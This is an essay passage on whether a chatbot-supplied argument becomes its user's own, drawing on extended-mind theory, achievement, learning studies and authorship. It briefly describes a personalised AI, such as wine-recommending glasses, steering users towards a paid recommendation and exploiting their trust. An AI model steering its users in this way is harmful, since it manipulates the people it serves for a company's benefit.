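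A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. In their statement on AI, which Cook (2026) reproduces in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they say that the main ideas behind the constructions are theirs, but that they used ChatGPT "extensively" to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and formalise their sketches. People are bad at remembering which ideas came from a chatbot, so readers may wonder how precisely anyone could separate their own ideas from ChatGPT's. Whether Mazor and Pass understand the proof does not depend on where its ideas came from, since they could have taken every idea from ChatGPT and still be able to explain, defend and adapt it.

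Understanding a result also lets people do more than cite it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in an earlier batch of OpenAI's papers could use those ideas for all sorts of new things.

Ana also spent a week putting a machine's argument into her own words, but her rewording was a much weaker test of her understanding than O'Donnell's was. If he had misunderstood a step and simplified it wrongly, his proof would probably have failed, and he or his readers could have found the error. Ana could have dropped the point that drivers do not pay for the delay they cause, and her case would still have sounded reasonable to most of the people in the room.

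## Can an AI count as part of the user's own mind?

Some philosophers would ask whether the chatbot's argument started outside Ana's mind. If the chatbot was working as part of her mind when she asked about the charge, its reasoning was already hers, and she didn't need to make it her own.

### Otto's notebook

The idea that an AI could be part of its user's mind comes from the thesis of extended cognition, that things outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) defends this thesis with an example from Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about a third of a second. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape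 for them, most people would call that part of the players' thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their more general parity principle is that any process we would readily call part of someone's thinking if it happened in the head is part of their thinking wherever it happens.

Clark and Chalmers' best-known example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, and that his belief was in his notebook.

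A common objection is that Otto at first believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about where the museum is when he read it. Clark replies in *Memento's Revenge* that we could equally say Inga at first believed only that the address was in her memory. We don't describe her that way, because she simply uses her memory, as Otto simply uses his notebook.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

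- **Constant use:** he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he reads there without question.
- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed a piece of information in the past for it to count as their belief, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. They doubt that the internet would count as part of most users' minds, but think that another person sometimes could. Their example is the basketball coach John Wooden, who could rarely remember a name and relied on his wife, Nell, who rarely forgot one.

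### Does a chatbot meet the conditions?

Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to say that Otto had a standing belief if he had looked in a guidebook only once. Ana asked one question on one evening, so her use was not constant enough. Someone who consults a chatbot before every decision at work might meet the condition of constant use.

Otto's notebook gives him the same address every time he looks. A chatbot on a phone is about as easy to reach, but it may answer the same question differently next month because the company has changed the model. Clark and Chalmers point out that the mere possibility of a surgeon tampering with Inga's brain does not take away her beliefs, but companies routinely do change their chatbots.

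Ana also fails the condition of automatic endorsement, because she read the answer twice and thought it over. Clark later described this condition as trusting the resource about as much as a clear memory and not usually examining what it provides critically. He thought that looking things up on Google with a phone would fail this condition, and that asking other people usually would too. Many chatbot users do meet it, including those of Shaw and Nave's participants who showed what the researchers call cognitive surrender.

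Past endorsement is the hardest condition for a chatbot to meet. Otto wrote and accepted what is in his notebook, whereas Ana had never considered most of the chatbot's five steps. Without this condition, we would have to say, strangely, that Ana believed whatever the chatbot was going to tell her, on any subject, before she asked. She might also have believed both the case for the charge and the case against it, since the chatbot can argue either one on request.

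These conditions concern standing beliefs, such as where a museum is. Composing an argument is a process, like turning a shape in Tetris, so a defender of extended cognition could rely on the parity principle alone. If Ana had composed the five steps in her head, everyone would have called it thinking. If a friend had composed them for her, that would have been thinking too, but it would have been the friend's. The parity principle helps to decide whether a process is thinking, but not whose thinking it is. Whose thinking it is hardly matters in Tetris, because the button only turns the shape, and the player decides when to press it and what to do next. It matters more in Ana's case, because the chatbot chose her conclusion, her reasons and their order.

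### Assistants that remember their users

An assistant with a memory of its user comes closer to Otto's notebook. Suppose Ana has used one for years, and it has stored her remarks about the night-shift cleaner along with a note it generated itself: "Judges fairness by the effect on poorer residents." Her remarks meet all four conditions if she relies on them as Otto relies on his entries. But she has never seen the note, so it is more like a line somebody else has slipped into Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe such a line, but do not answer.

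The assistant could use this material to write a new argument that suits Ana perfectly. She might even recognise it as what she would have said. But until she had considered it, the argument would only be a prediction of what she would accept.

Another problem, described in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024), is that people usually adapt a notebook to their own needs, but a company does much of the adapting of a personalised AI and may also adapt it to the company's aims. In the paper's example, a diner hesitates over a wine list until a pair of AI glasses whispers the name of a wine. The wine suits the diner's taste and the fish, but so do two others on the list, and the diner has no way of knowing that the chosen wine's maker paid for the recommendation.

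It may also matter who looks up the stored information. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, consider whether a language model could itself have an extended mind. They connected a GPT model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, and named the result Digital Andy. When someone typed a question, an app found relevant passages and passed them to the model with the question. The paper concludes that the database probably does not extend the model's mind, because the app looks things up for the model, whereas Otto consults his notebook himself. This was the lead author's view, and the three did not all agree on how much the difference matters. If it matters for people too, the case for counting an assistant as part of Ana's mind is weaker when the assistant decides when to consult its records about her than when it waits for her to ask.

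Smart and colleagues also argue that a tool isn't ruled out as part of a person's mind just because the person could have done the task without it. Someone who can multiply 777 by 999 in their head may still use pen and paper, and if using pen and paper extends anyone's thinking, it extends theirs too. So the chatbot would not be ruled out just because Ana could have worked out the case for the charge without it.

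### Is being connected to a mind enough?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that arguments for extended minds usually commit what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which means inferring that something is part of a person's thinking because it is causally connected to that thinking. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is using it. Nerves, similarly, make a muscle contract but are not part of the muscle. In their view, trust and constant use don't help the argument, because a person could carry a rock everywhere and trust it completely without it becoming part of their mind.

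Clark thinks the joke about a pencil thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 misses the point. In a passage quoted in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), he calls it "almost unintelligible" to ask whether a pencil or a neuron is itself cognitive. No single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. He thinks a thing's role in the whole system is what matters. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, he attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding.

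He has a similar reply to Keith Butler, who argued that external things are not part of the mind because the brain always makes the final decision. Clark answers that this test would also exclude a person's long-term memories, which inform decisions without making them. So the chatbot could still count as part of Ana's mind even though she decided about the charge herself.

Adams and Aizawa propose that any cognitive process must involve content whose meaning, unlike that of written words, does not come from convention. They also require it to work through certain kinds of causal process, which they think occur only in brains. *Extended mathematical cognition* disputes the first requirement. It uses Richard Menary's theory of how people integrate written symbols into their thinking to argue that some external representations have meaning that does not come from convention.

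Adams and Aizawa's evidence for the second part is out of date. They listed personal computers and mobile phones among devices that process information differently from brains, and said this was why such devices could not handle language or recognise faces in varied conditions. Computers now do both. They may still do so very differently from brains, but Adams and Aizawa can no longer cite these failures as evidence.

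This is a stronger reason to say that a chatbot thinks than to say that it is part of Ana's mind. The more its processing resembles thought, the more the chatbot resembles another thinker, and Clark and Chalmers count other people as part of someone's mind only in unusual cases.

### Between a tool and a colleague

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that generative AI is neither an ordinary tool nor a colleague. They describe someone at a conference who is trying to say what is wrong with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing and cannot find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker gratefully uses it to express an opinion they already held. AI systems increasingly make such suggestions. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term "generative midtended cognition", which they place between *intended* and *extended*, for cases where a system's contributions become part of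 how a person intentionally produces something and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the product.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that older theories of extended cognition fail for AI because those theories assumed that only the person contributes anything purposeful. On that assumption, a tool that people use without noticing it, such as a blind person's cane, seems well integrated with its user. But Pérez-Verdugo imagines a smart racket that corrects a player's strokes. It could feel as natural as the cane because it anticipates the player's next move and intervenes too quickly for the player to notice. So a smooth experience no longer shows that the person is in control. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo don't treat AI as a true social partner either, because they deny that it has purposes of its own.

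They also distinguish uses of AI by how finely the person's and the AI's contributions are mixed. People who exchange whole paragraphs or texts with an AI are having something like a conversation. In midtended cognition, the exchange happens at a smaller scale, as when autocomplete supplies the next word while the writer is still forming the sentence. By this standard, Ana had a conversation, and the people who wrote about the death penalty with a slanted autocomplete are much better examples of midtended cognition.

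Midtended cognition does not guarantee ownership. Its definition requires a sense of agency or authorship, which a writer can have without noticing a slant in the AI's suggestions. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that someone can feel like the author of a product that is not fully authentic. They say people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to write, but also out of "trust, laziness or fear that one's own standards are lower" than the AI's. A writer could feel the same sense of authorship in each case.

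### The trouble with automatic trust

Automatic endorsement is a problem for anyone who hopes that extended cognition will make a chatbot's reasoning their own. The more readily Ana accepts what the chatbot writes, the stronger the case for counting it as part of her mind. But if she accepts its conclusion without considering how the reasons support it, she has not done the reasoning. If she does consider how they support it, the reasoning can become hers, but then she has treated the chatbot as an adviser and checked its work.

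Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reach a similar conclusion from the evidence that language models are overconfident. They say that people should not automatically endorse a model's output, so a model used well is "consulted, not extended". They prefer to call such systems "AI extenders", a term from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold that does not require automatic endorsement. This term avoids the conflict between trust and scrutiny but does not establish whose reasoning an AI extender produces.

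Otto avoids this problem because he checked and accepted the address when he wrote it down, so when he trusts the notebook he is relying on his own past judgement. If we drop the requirement of past endorsement so that chatbots can count as part of the user's mind, we also lose what made Otto's automatic trust reasonable. Otto also needs only the address, which contains no reasoning for him to miss.

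Perhaps Ana could also check in advance, by testing a chatbot for months before relying on it, which is roughly how people come to trust a calculator. That would give her good grounds for trusting the chatbot in general, but she still wouldn't have judged this argument.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny raises a different worry about trust. He argues that signals within the body need little checking because its parts evolved to cooperate, whereas information from outside may come from someone who wants to deceive. Clark replies that people are not nearly so careful about checking what they perceive. For example, viewers often miss large changes to a filmed scene while attending to something else. Clark thinks this unguarded reliance on the world may even support the idea of extended minds. But a company could also exploit it to influence Ana.

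### Cognitive integration

Some philosophers of knowledge would require cognitive integration instead of automatic trust. Duncan Pritchard, in *Cognitive Ability and the Extended Cognition Thesis* (2010), argues that a reliable process gives someone knowledge only if it is properly integrated with their other cognitive abilities, so that they deserve significant credit for being right. He discusses Keith Lehrer's example of Truetemp, who has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature without his knowing it is there. Truetemp accepts these beliefs without question, but most philosophers think they are not knowledge. If he found out about the device and confirmed that it was reliable, it could become integrated with his other abilities. J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup, in *Varieties of Cognitive Integration* (2020), look for an account of integration that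 would count some tools as part of the mind without counting everything a person can reach.

According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, some theorists of the extended mind think a tool's integration into the user's mind depends on its causal role, while others think it depends on how the user physically manipulates it. If it depends on manipulation, a pencil is a stronger candidate than a chatbot, because someone doing long multiplication writes every digit, while someone asking a chatbot may type only the question.

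If integration requires people to notice when something goes wrong, they could trust a tool and still use their own judgement. Inga doesn't check her memory every time she uses it, but she would start to doubt it if she reached 53rd Street and found a car park. People could rely on a chatbot in the same way, accepting most answers but stopping when one conflicts with something they know. Someone who did this well would notice a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

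This largely resolves the conflict for answers that a person can check, but it helps less with arguments like Ana's. An argument can be accurate but one-sided, and then it may contradict nothing the reader knows. For the same reason, knowing the statistical methods did little to protect the analysts who worked with Claude.

Integration is also a requirement for knowledge, and people can know things without having reasoned their way to them. Once Truetemp had tested his device, he could know that it was 18 degrees outside, but he would not have worked it out. People don't work out much of what their own brains produce either. Clark and Chalmers note that processes outside consciousness are crucial to retrieving memories and learning skills. When someone remembers a forgotten name in the shower, their own mind has produced it, but they could not explain how.

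Suppose Ana had worn an earpiece at the meeting and repeated the chatbot's answer to the shopkeeper's question about Sunday mornings. A defender of extended cognition might say that Ana and the chatbot together understood the argument, and that the earpiece matters no more than an implant would. But if an implant gave Ana sentences she could not explain, few people would say she understood them just because the device was inside her skull. Her answer with the earpiece may be good enough if the shopkeeper only wants to know whether the charge should apply on Sundays, but he should ask her to answer without it if he wants to know whether she understands her own case.

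## What happens to learning and achievement when the argument comes ready-made?

If Ana took out the earpiece and still answered the shopkeeper well, he would know that she understood her case, but not how she came to understand it. She might have puzzled over the steps all week, or the chatbot might have explained them so clearly that she saw the point at once. Many people would admire her more if she had worked it out herself, even though she could do the same things either way, because they would be crediting her with an achievement. Someone who gets an argument ready-made could lose the achievement, the understanding or the pride people take in their work, and still keep the other two.

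### What makes something an achievement

Much of the debate about achievement and AI starts from the philosopher Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015). In *Featured Philosop-her* (Bradford, 2016), she describes an achievement as a difficult process that leads to a product, which the person must bring about competently enough to deserve credit for it. The product itself can be worthless. Climbing Mount Everest is an achievement even though being at the summit does nobody any good, but reaching the summit by helicopter is too easy to count. Difficulty also varies between people, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for someone with one arm.

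Hard work alone does not make something an achievement, because people can struggle towards a goal with a hopelessly confused idea of what they are doing. Bradford also requires competence, which rules out such cases but allows for luck, as in the development of penicillin. She thinks achievements are valuable because people flourish by exercising characteristically human capacities, such as the will in difficult activities and reason in competent ones.

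On this account, the five-step argument is not Ana's achievement, because typing one question is easy. But understanding the argument could be an achievement if she found it hard, and so could defending it at the meeting if she dreads public speaking.

A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether effort can matter so much, using the example of a hypothetical poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, without any exercise of willpower. Bradford could reply that most writers would find such poems difficult, but Bradford's account bases the value of an achievement on the effort the person actually makes. If the poems are still achievements, ease can't fully explain why Ana's argument isn't one. A better reason is that Ana, unlike the poet, did not produce the work herself but only asked the question.

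Bradford does not think people should do everything the hard way. Washing clothes in a basin is difficult, but most people have more valuable achievements to pursue. Ana gave up the chance to devise a case for road charges, and whether that was a real loss depends on what she did with the time she saved.

### Can someone else hand over understanding?

Duncan Pritchard thinks that understanding why something is so is an achievement. Whiting (2012) quotes two of his definitions of achievement in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*. In the weak sense, an achievement is any success due to a person's ability, such as picking up a mug of tea. In the strong sense, the person must also overcome a significant obstacle or use a significant level of ability. Pritchard holds that understanding always involves an achievement in the strong sense. Carter and Gordon explain in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding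 and the Value Problem* that this claim is central to his case that understanding has a special value that people often mistakenly attribute to knowledge.

Pritchard gives the example of a small child whose parent says that faulty wiring burned the house down. The child now knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, because the child has no idea how wiring could start a fire. The child gained the knowledge easily, and Pritchard thinks understanding would have required more of the child. If Pritchard is right, no chatbot could give Ana understanding without an achievement on her part.

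Whiting replies with an example in which his lettuces are failing and his son comes in from the garden and tells him that slugs are eating them. Whiting now understands why the lettuces are failing, but the success is mainly his son's. Pritchard himself says something similar about a novice archer who hits the target while an expert steadies his arm.

Whiting's example works because he already knew what slugs do to leaves, whereas the child lacked background knowledge about wiring. So how easily someone can pass on understanding seems to depend on what the listener already knows. Anyone who has sat in traffic will immediately see how each extra car slows everyone else down, but Ana may have to think harder about why people do more of something when others bear part of the cost.

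Whiting also objects more generally that even if coming to understand something were always an achievement, this would explain only why it is good to *come to* understand, not why it is good to understand. People can have the good of understanding without having achieved much in getting there. A pupil with a brilliant teacher may grasp fractions with little struggle and be just as able to use them as a pupil who struggled for a month.

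### The achievement gap

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2021) used Bradford's work to argue that automation can take achievements away from people at work. According to Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, they consider four things: how valuable the result is, how much the person did to cause it, how much effort and commitment it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They argue that automation can reduce the first three. An "achievement gap" appears where people can no longer achieve something in their work that they once could.

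The size of the gap depends partly on the work left to people. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish supervising a machine, maintaining it and following its orders. The analysts who worked with Claude were officially supervising it, but those who accepted all four of its recommendations without asking about alternatives were close to following orders. Nyholm also applies the idea to writing with AI. Big Think quotes his warning that when we hand over such tasks, we end up "limiting our own contributions to outcomes."

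Scripter accepts that such gaps will appear but doubts that there will be fewer achievements overall. He describes two ways automation can create achievements. In "achievement spread", a machine takes over a smaller task, which helps less skilled people achieve a larger aim. An AI that diagnoses cancer takes some achievement away from the specialists who spent years learning to do it, but it could let a doctor in rural West Virginia save patients who would otherwise die. In an "achievement swap", people spend the time they save on something else that is difficult and worthwhile. An economist told Scripter that this had happened in his field, where statistical software took over laborious calculations and left researchers more time to design their models.

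The chatbot may have produced achievement spread for Ana. If her larger aim was to take part in a decision about her city, the chatbot helped her do so without training in economics. But Scripter expects achievement spread mainly where people are not competing. One doctor's cure takes nothing away from another's, but Ana gains no advantage from her chatbot if the opponents of the charge all have one too.

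The argument that AI frees people to achieve other things is weaker for students. A teacher who sets an essay on road charges does not need the essay. The aim is for the student to learn to construct an argument, so an AI that constructs it has taken over the main task. The student could use the time saved to study something harder, but finishing the essay quickly does not make that likely.

### Directing the machine

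Another reply to Danaher and Nyholm is that directing an AI well can itself be an achievement. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) treats prompting, reading and revising as ways to develop a philosophical argument, not only to express one the philosopher already has. Someone who spends a month on this, rejecting weak versions and finding counterexamples, does something difficult that requires competence, even with an AI's help.

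This defence covers only people who can judge what the AI gives them. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) raises the concern that novices can now produce expert-level work without developing the usual skills, and that people often have to supervise work they could not do themselves. They may still be qualified to supervise it if they can judge it, just as a conductor need not be able to play the oboe but has to hear when it is out of tune. Someone who asks for a legal argument and cannot tell a good one from a bad one lacks the competence that Bradford requires, however many prompts they write.

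The AI that a skilled director uses may also have an achievement of its own. Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* that the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account, and that the achievement was AlphaGo's own. The director's achievement still stands, because directing a machine is a different accomplishment from doing what the machine did.

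### How people feel about what they made with AI

None of these arguments says how people feel about work they did with AI. Three studies at the University of Essex asked 651 adults in the United States and Britain, all of whom used AI at least twice a week. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, had each participant recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and rate both on scales from 1 to 7. These are the averages from the second study, which had 250 British participants and a plan of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance:

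| Rating | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Felt authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| The work reflects who they are | 5.43 | 4.15 |
| Positive feelings, such as pride and inspiration | 5.47 | 4.56 |
| Motivated by the activity itself | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| It took effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| It is of good quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Felt guilty | 1.41 | 1.84 |

People felt less authentic and enjoyed themselves less when they worked with AI. They also felt guiltier, though hardly anyone felt very guilty.

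Carson and colleagues then tested whether reduced effort explained these differences. Once they adjusted for how much effort people said each work had taken, the differences in motivation and quality disappeared, but those in authenticity and positive feelings remained. This may be because AI also adds ideas and choices that are not the person's own, which may make people feel less authentic even when they have worked hard. However, people rated their own effort, so the adjustment may not have removed the whole effect of effort.

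The researchers' preferred explanation is love, which they measured with statements such as "It contains love". Differences in love accounted for about 55 percent of the difference in authenticity. In the third study, they had people dwell on either the exciting or the dull parts of work they had made alone, to try to change how much love they felt for it. This changed neither love nor authenticity, so there is no evidence that one causes the other. Both ratings may largely reflect whether the work feels like the person's own.

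The biggest weakness is that participants chose which works to recall. In the British study, 59 people recalled a craft or hobby project they had made alone, but only 25 recalled one they had made with AI. People may make the projects they love without AI and use it for the rest, in which case AI would not be the cause of the lower ratings. Authenticity was also only weakly related to how large a part AI had played (a correlation of −0.13). Carson and colleagues take this to mean that any use of AI reduces authenticity, but we would expect the same weak correlation if the kind of project, or a general dislike of AI, mattered more than what the AI did.

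Using AI may also reduce motivation afterwards. Wu and colleagues (2025), cited by Carson and colleagues, found that people who had used AI for creative work later lost more motivation and became more bored than people who had relied on their own effort. This would be worrying for students, who have to do some of their work without AI.

Studies of teaching have found more favourable results. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students were more motivated with AI-assisted teaching than with conventional teaching. Both findings can be true, because an AI that gives feedback can make a difficult task feel manageable, while one that does the interesting part can make the next task feel dull. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* similarly warns that workers who play a passive part in the early stages of a creative task can be less satisfied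 and do worse work.

### The same facts, but shallower advice

The Essex studies don't show whether people learned less, because people can enjoy something less and still learn just as much from it. Melumad and Yun (2025) measured learning more directly in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Participants learned about a topic from either a language model's summary or ordinary web search, then wrote advice about it.

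Those who had used the language model developed shallower knowledge. They felt less invested in the advice they wrote, which was also sparser and less original. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* explains that the researchers assessed depth using participants' own reports, human judges and text-analysis software. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice from language model users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025).

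In some of the experiments, Melumad and Yun gave both groups identical facts to rule out the possibility that the groups differed because they had read different things. The difference remained, and adding live web links to the summaries did not remove it either. The more likely cause is that people given a summary have nothing to find, compare or put together. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad writes that getting a polished answer and moving on "feels like effortless learning".

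If Pierce, Kostova and Dirks are right, people who feel less invested in what they learned should also feel less ownership of it.

These experiments are the strongest evidence here that ready-made material can reduce learning, though they have limits. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the researchers did not tie participants' pay to the quality of their advice. People with a stake in the result might read a summary more carefully. Thin advice is also only indirect evidence of poor understanding, since some people understand a topic well but don't care to write much about it. Finally, the experiments compared AI with web search, but Ana might otherwise have read one newspaper column about the charge, which would also have left her little to put together.

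### Quoting one's own essay

The best-known study of learning and AI is much smaller. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays in three sessions, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tool, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The paper, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, reports that the ChatGPT group felt the least ownership of their essays, were worst at quoting from them and had the weakest connectivity between brain areas. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions, and those who had been using ChatGPT still showed some of these effects when they wrote with no tool, according to *PAUSE* (2026). Kosmyna and colleagues call this reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

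Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the study cannot support such strong conclusions. They calculate that it would have needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some comparisons between essay topics rest on two to four essays per group. The study also reports contradictory results for the fourth session. In one place, it reports that people who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted more accurately than those who switched the other way, and in another, that they quoted less accurately.

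Their criticism of the ownership result is that the interviews asked people how much they saw themselves as the author, so low answers may partly be accurate reports of who wrote what. The same applies to the ratings in Gero and colleagues' study.

Quoting is also a poor test of understanding. People can explain an essay's argument without remembering a single sentence, and an actor can recite a speech without following it. Sentences from ChatGPT may also be more complex and so harder to memorise. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments, which would have been more informative, but did not report the answers. The search-engine group quoted as well as the people who had no tool, so any harm does not come from every kind of outside help. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, too, the people who had to find and combine sources did better.

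### A good argument and a small part in it

A teacher who sees only a finished essay cannot tell how much of the reasoning the student did. In *Defensible but Not Owned*, a pilot study published in August 2026, Yu, Tu and colleagues tried to measure the essay and the student's part in it separately. Fifty-two undergraduates advised an imaginary city council on whether AI tutors should partly replace schoolteachers. They framed the problem, took a position, discussed it with an AI adviser that also presented other people's views, and then wrote a policy. Nine did the exercise more than once, making 61 sessions in all.

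Each session received a score from 0 to 100 for "argument defensibility", based only on how well the final text supports its claims, qualifies them and answers objections. A separate score for "epistemic ownership" rises when the final text differs from the AI's suggestions and when the student is recorded revising or disagreeing with them, and it falls when the student copies them word for word. This second score estimates what the student contributed. Its name is misleading in one respect, because nobody asked the students whether the argument felt like theirs.

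On average, the arguments scored 70.3 and the students' contributions scored 27.8. In 46 of the 61 sessions, or 75 percent, the argument scored at least 60 and the student's contribution less than 40. Students did 78 percent of their pasting in the final stage. A teacher who marked only the policies would have passed most of these students without learning whether they could have produced the arguments.

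The exercise encouraged this result, however. In the final stage, the screen showed an AI-written policy next to the box where students were supposed to write their own. It also displayed the notes students had made earlier, so some of what they pasted may have been their own work. There was no comparison group without an AI draft.

The ownership score may also be unfair to students. Yu and colleagues argue that the low scores are not an artefact of the scale, because the other scores varied widely. But variation in the other scores is not evidence about the ownership scale, where scores varied much less. If the scale penalised nearly everyone for using a draft that the exercise had given them, we would expect low scores with little variation.

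The score also depends heavily on wording. Ana would probably do well on it because she put most of the chatbot's argument into her own words, even though the chatbot had supplied every step. A student would do badly if they worked out a position alone, then pasted in an AI draft that expressed it perfectly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that students could also raise their scores by running the AI's text through another AI. The researchers would have needed to ask questions like the shopkeeper's about Sunday mornings to find out which students understood their policies.

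### Where the wider evidence on learning stands

The wider research on AI in education is more positive than these studies suggest. *The calculator analogy* describes four large meta-analyses from 2025, all of which found that using language models was generally associated with better achievement and more knowledge. In one of them, the gains were largest for knowledge and skills, and smaller and more fragile for students' autonomy and agency.

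*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomised trials, with 955 students in total, of language models used as personalised learning aids. On average, students who used the models scored about half a standard deviation higher on tests of theory. But the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.81 standard deviations to a gain of 1.88, and the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

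Part of the variation probably comes from how much work the AI leaves to the student. A learning aid that explains a topic and sets questions still requires the student to answer them, whereas a finished essay leaves almost nothing to do. The guided hints that worked best in Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment also left people with work to do.

Evidence from ordinary study habits is less encouraging. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions over ten years with a tutoring program that adapts to each student. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that are easy to hand to an AI. They later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained. The link with ChatGPT is inferred from the timing and the kinds of problem affected, but the supervised questions measured what students could do without help, which can be hard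 to judge from a polished essay.

### Losing the feeling or losing the understanding

Few of these studies show both that AI makes people feel detached from their work and that it stops them learning, although people often cite the studies together as evidence for both claims.

| Study | Effect on how people feel | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Carson and colleagues | Less authenticity and enjoyment, in works people chose to recall | Not tested |
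| Wu and colleagues | Less motivation and more boredom afterwards | The finding concerns motivation only |
| Melumad and Yun | Less investment in the advice | Shallower knowledge and thinner advice |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Least ownership with ChatGPT | Worse quoting, which tests memory for wording |
| Yu and colleagues | Nobody asked the students | A small contribution to the text, but no test of understanding |
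| The tutoring records in *PAUSE* | The records concern behaviour | Worse retention later |

People can feel less invested and also learn less without one causing the other. Melumad and Yun's participants, for example, might have felt less invested and learned less because they had done less.

Students can also feel more engaged while learning less. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged with the material but did worse on a test than students who studied in the traditional way. A teacher who relied on how engaged those students felt would have recommended the method that taught them less. A teacher could also make the opposite error with a student who feels no pride in an argument because an AI explained it, but who understands it perfectly well.

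The losses also differ in whether people can reverse them. If Ana does not yet understand why a charge reduces traffic, she can work through new cases until she does, and her pride may grow as she learns. But she can no longer work out the argument without help, because she has already read the answer.

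## Who deserves credit and blame for an argument an AI supplied?

Ana's neighbours may congratulate her if her case wins over the meeting, but they may also blame her for misleading them if poorer residents in her city turn out to hardly use the buses. She can accept the blame by admitting that she should have checked. Whether she can also accept the congratulations depends partly on what makes someone the author of an argument.

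### Authorship as answerability

In 2026 Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, confronted the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg on television for using AI while writing his autobiography, and concluded that he had not written the book himself. In *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, Bjerre (2026) rejects the assumption that a person's authorship shrinks as a machine does more. Bjerre sees the author as the person who can answer for a text, whether or not every thought in it began with them.

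One argument for this view is that nobody is the sole origin of what they write. Following the critic Roland Barthes, Bjerre points out that writers use a language they did not invent and concepts they inherited, with help from teachers, editors and books. If outside help cancelled authorship, there would be no authors. Bjerre also draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, for whom an author's name attributes a text to someone others can call on to answer for it. Readers need such a person to explain an unclear step, defend the argument against an objection, and correct it if a premise turns out to be false, and it hardly matters for these purposes where a sentence came from.

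Bjerre thinks AI does harm when it erodes people's ability to understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for their work. So Thorborg could not become the author of a chapter just by approving it, or by taking responsibility for it as Schnell did for his texts. Readers can check whether a signer meets this standard by asking the signer questions, which is easier than reconstructing months of chats.

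Bjerre's example of good practice comes from a study of 70 clinicians working through diagnostic cases. They scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when an AI gave a second opinion after their own, and 85 percent when the AI went first and they evaluated its answer. Patients want the right diagnosis and seldom care who thought of it, so the example is less helpful for cases where people do care, such as when they admire an argument.

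A mathematics teacher can explain Pythagoras's theorem, defend it against a sceptical pupil and correct a botched proof. She is fully answerable for what she teaches, but nobody admires her for discovering the theorem. If she published it as her own, she would be a fraud, however well she answered questions about it. So a person can be answerable for an argument without deserving admiration for devising it. The teacher may still deserve admiration for teaching the theorem well. Similarly, Ana would deserve full credit for a good answer to the shopkeeper's question about Sunday mornings, because the chatbot did not supply that answer.

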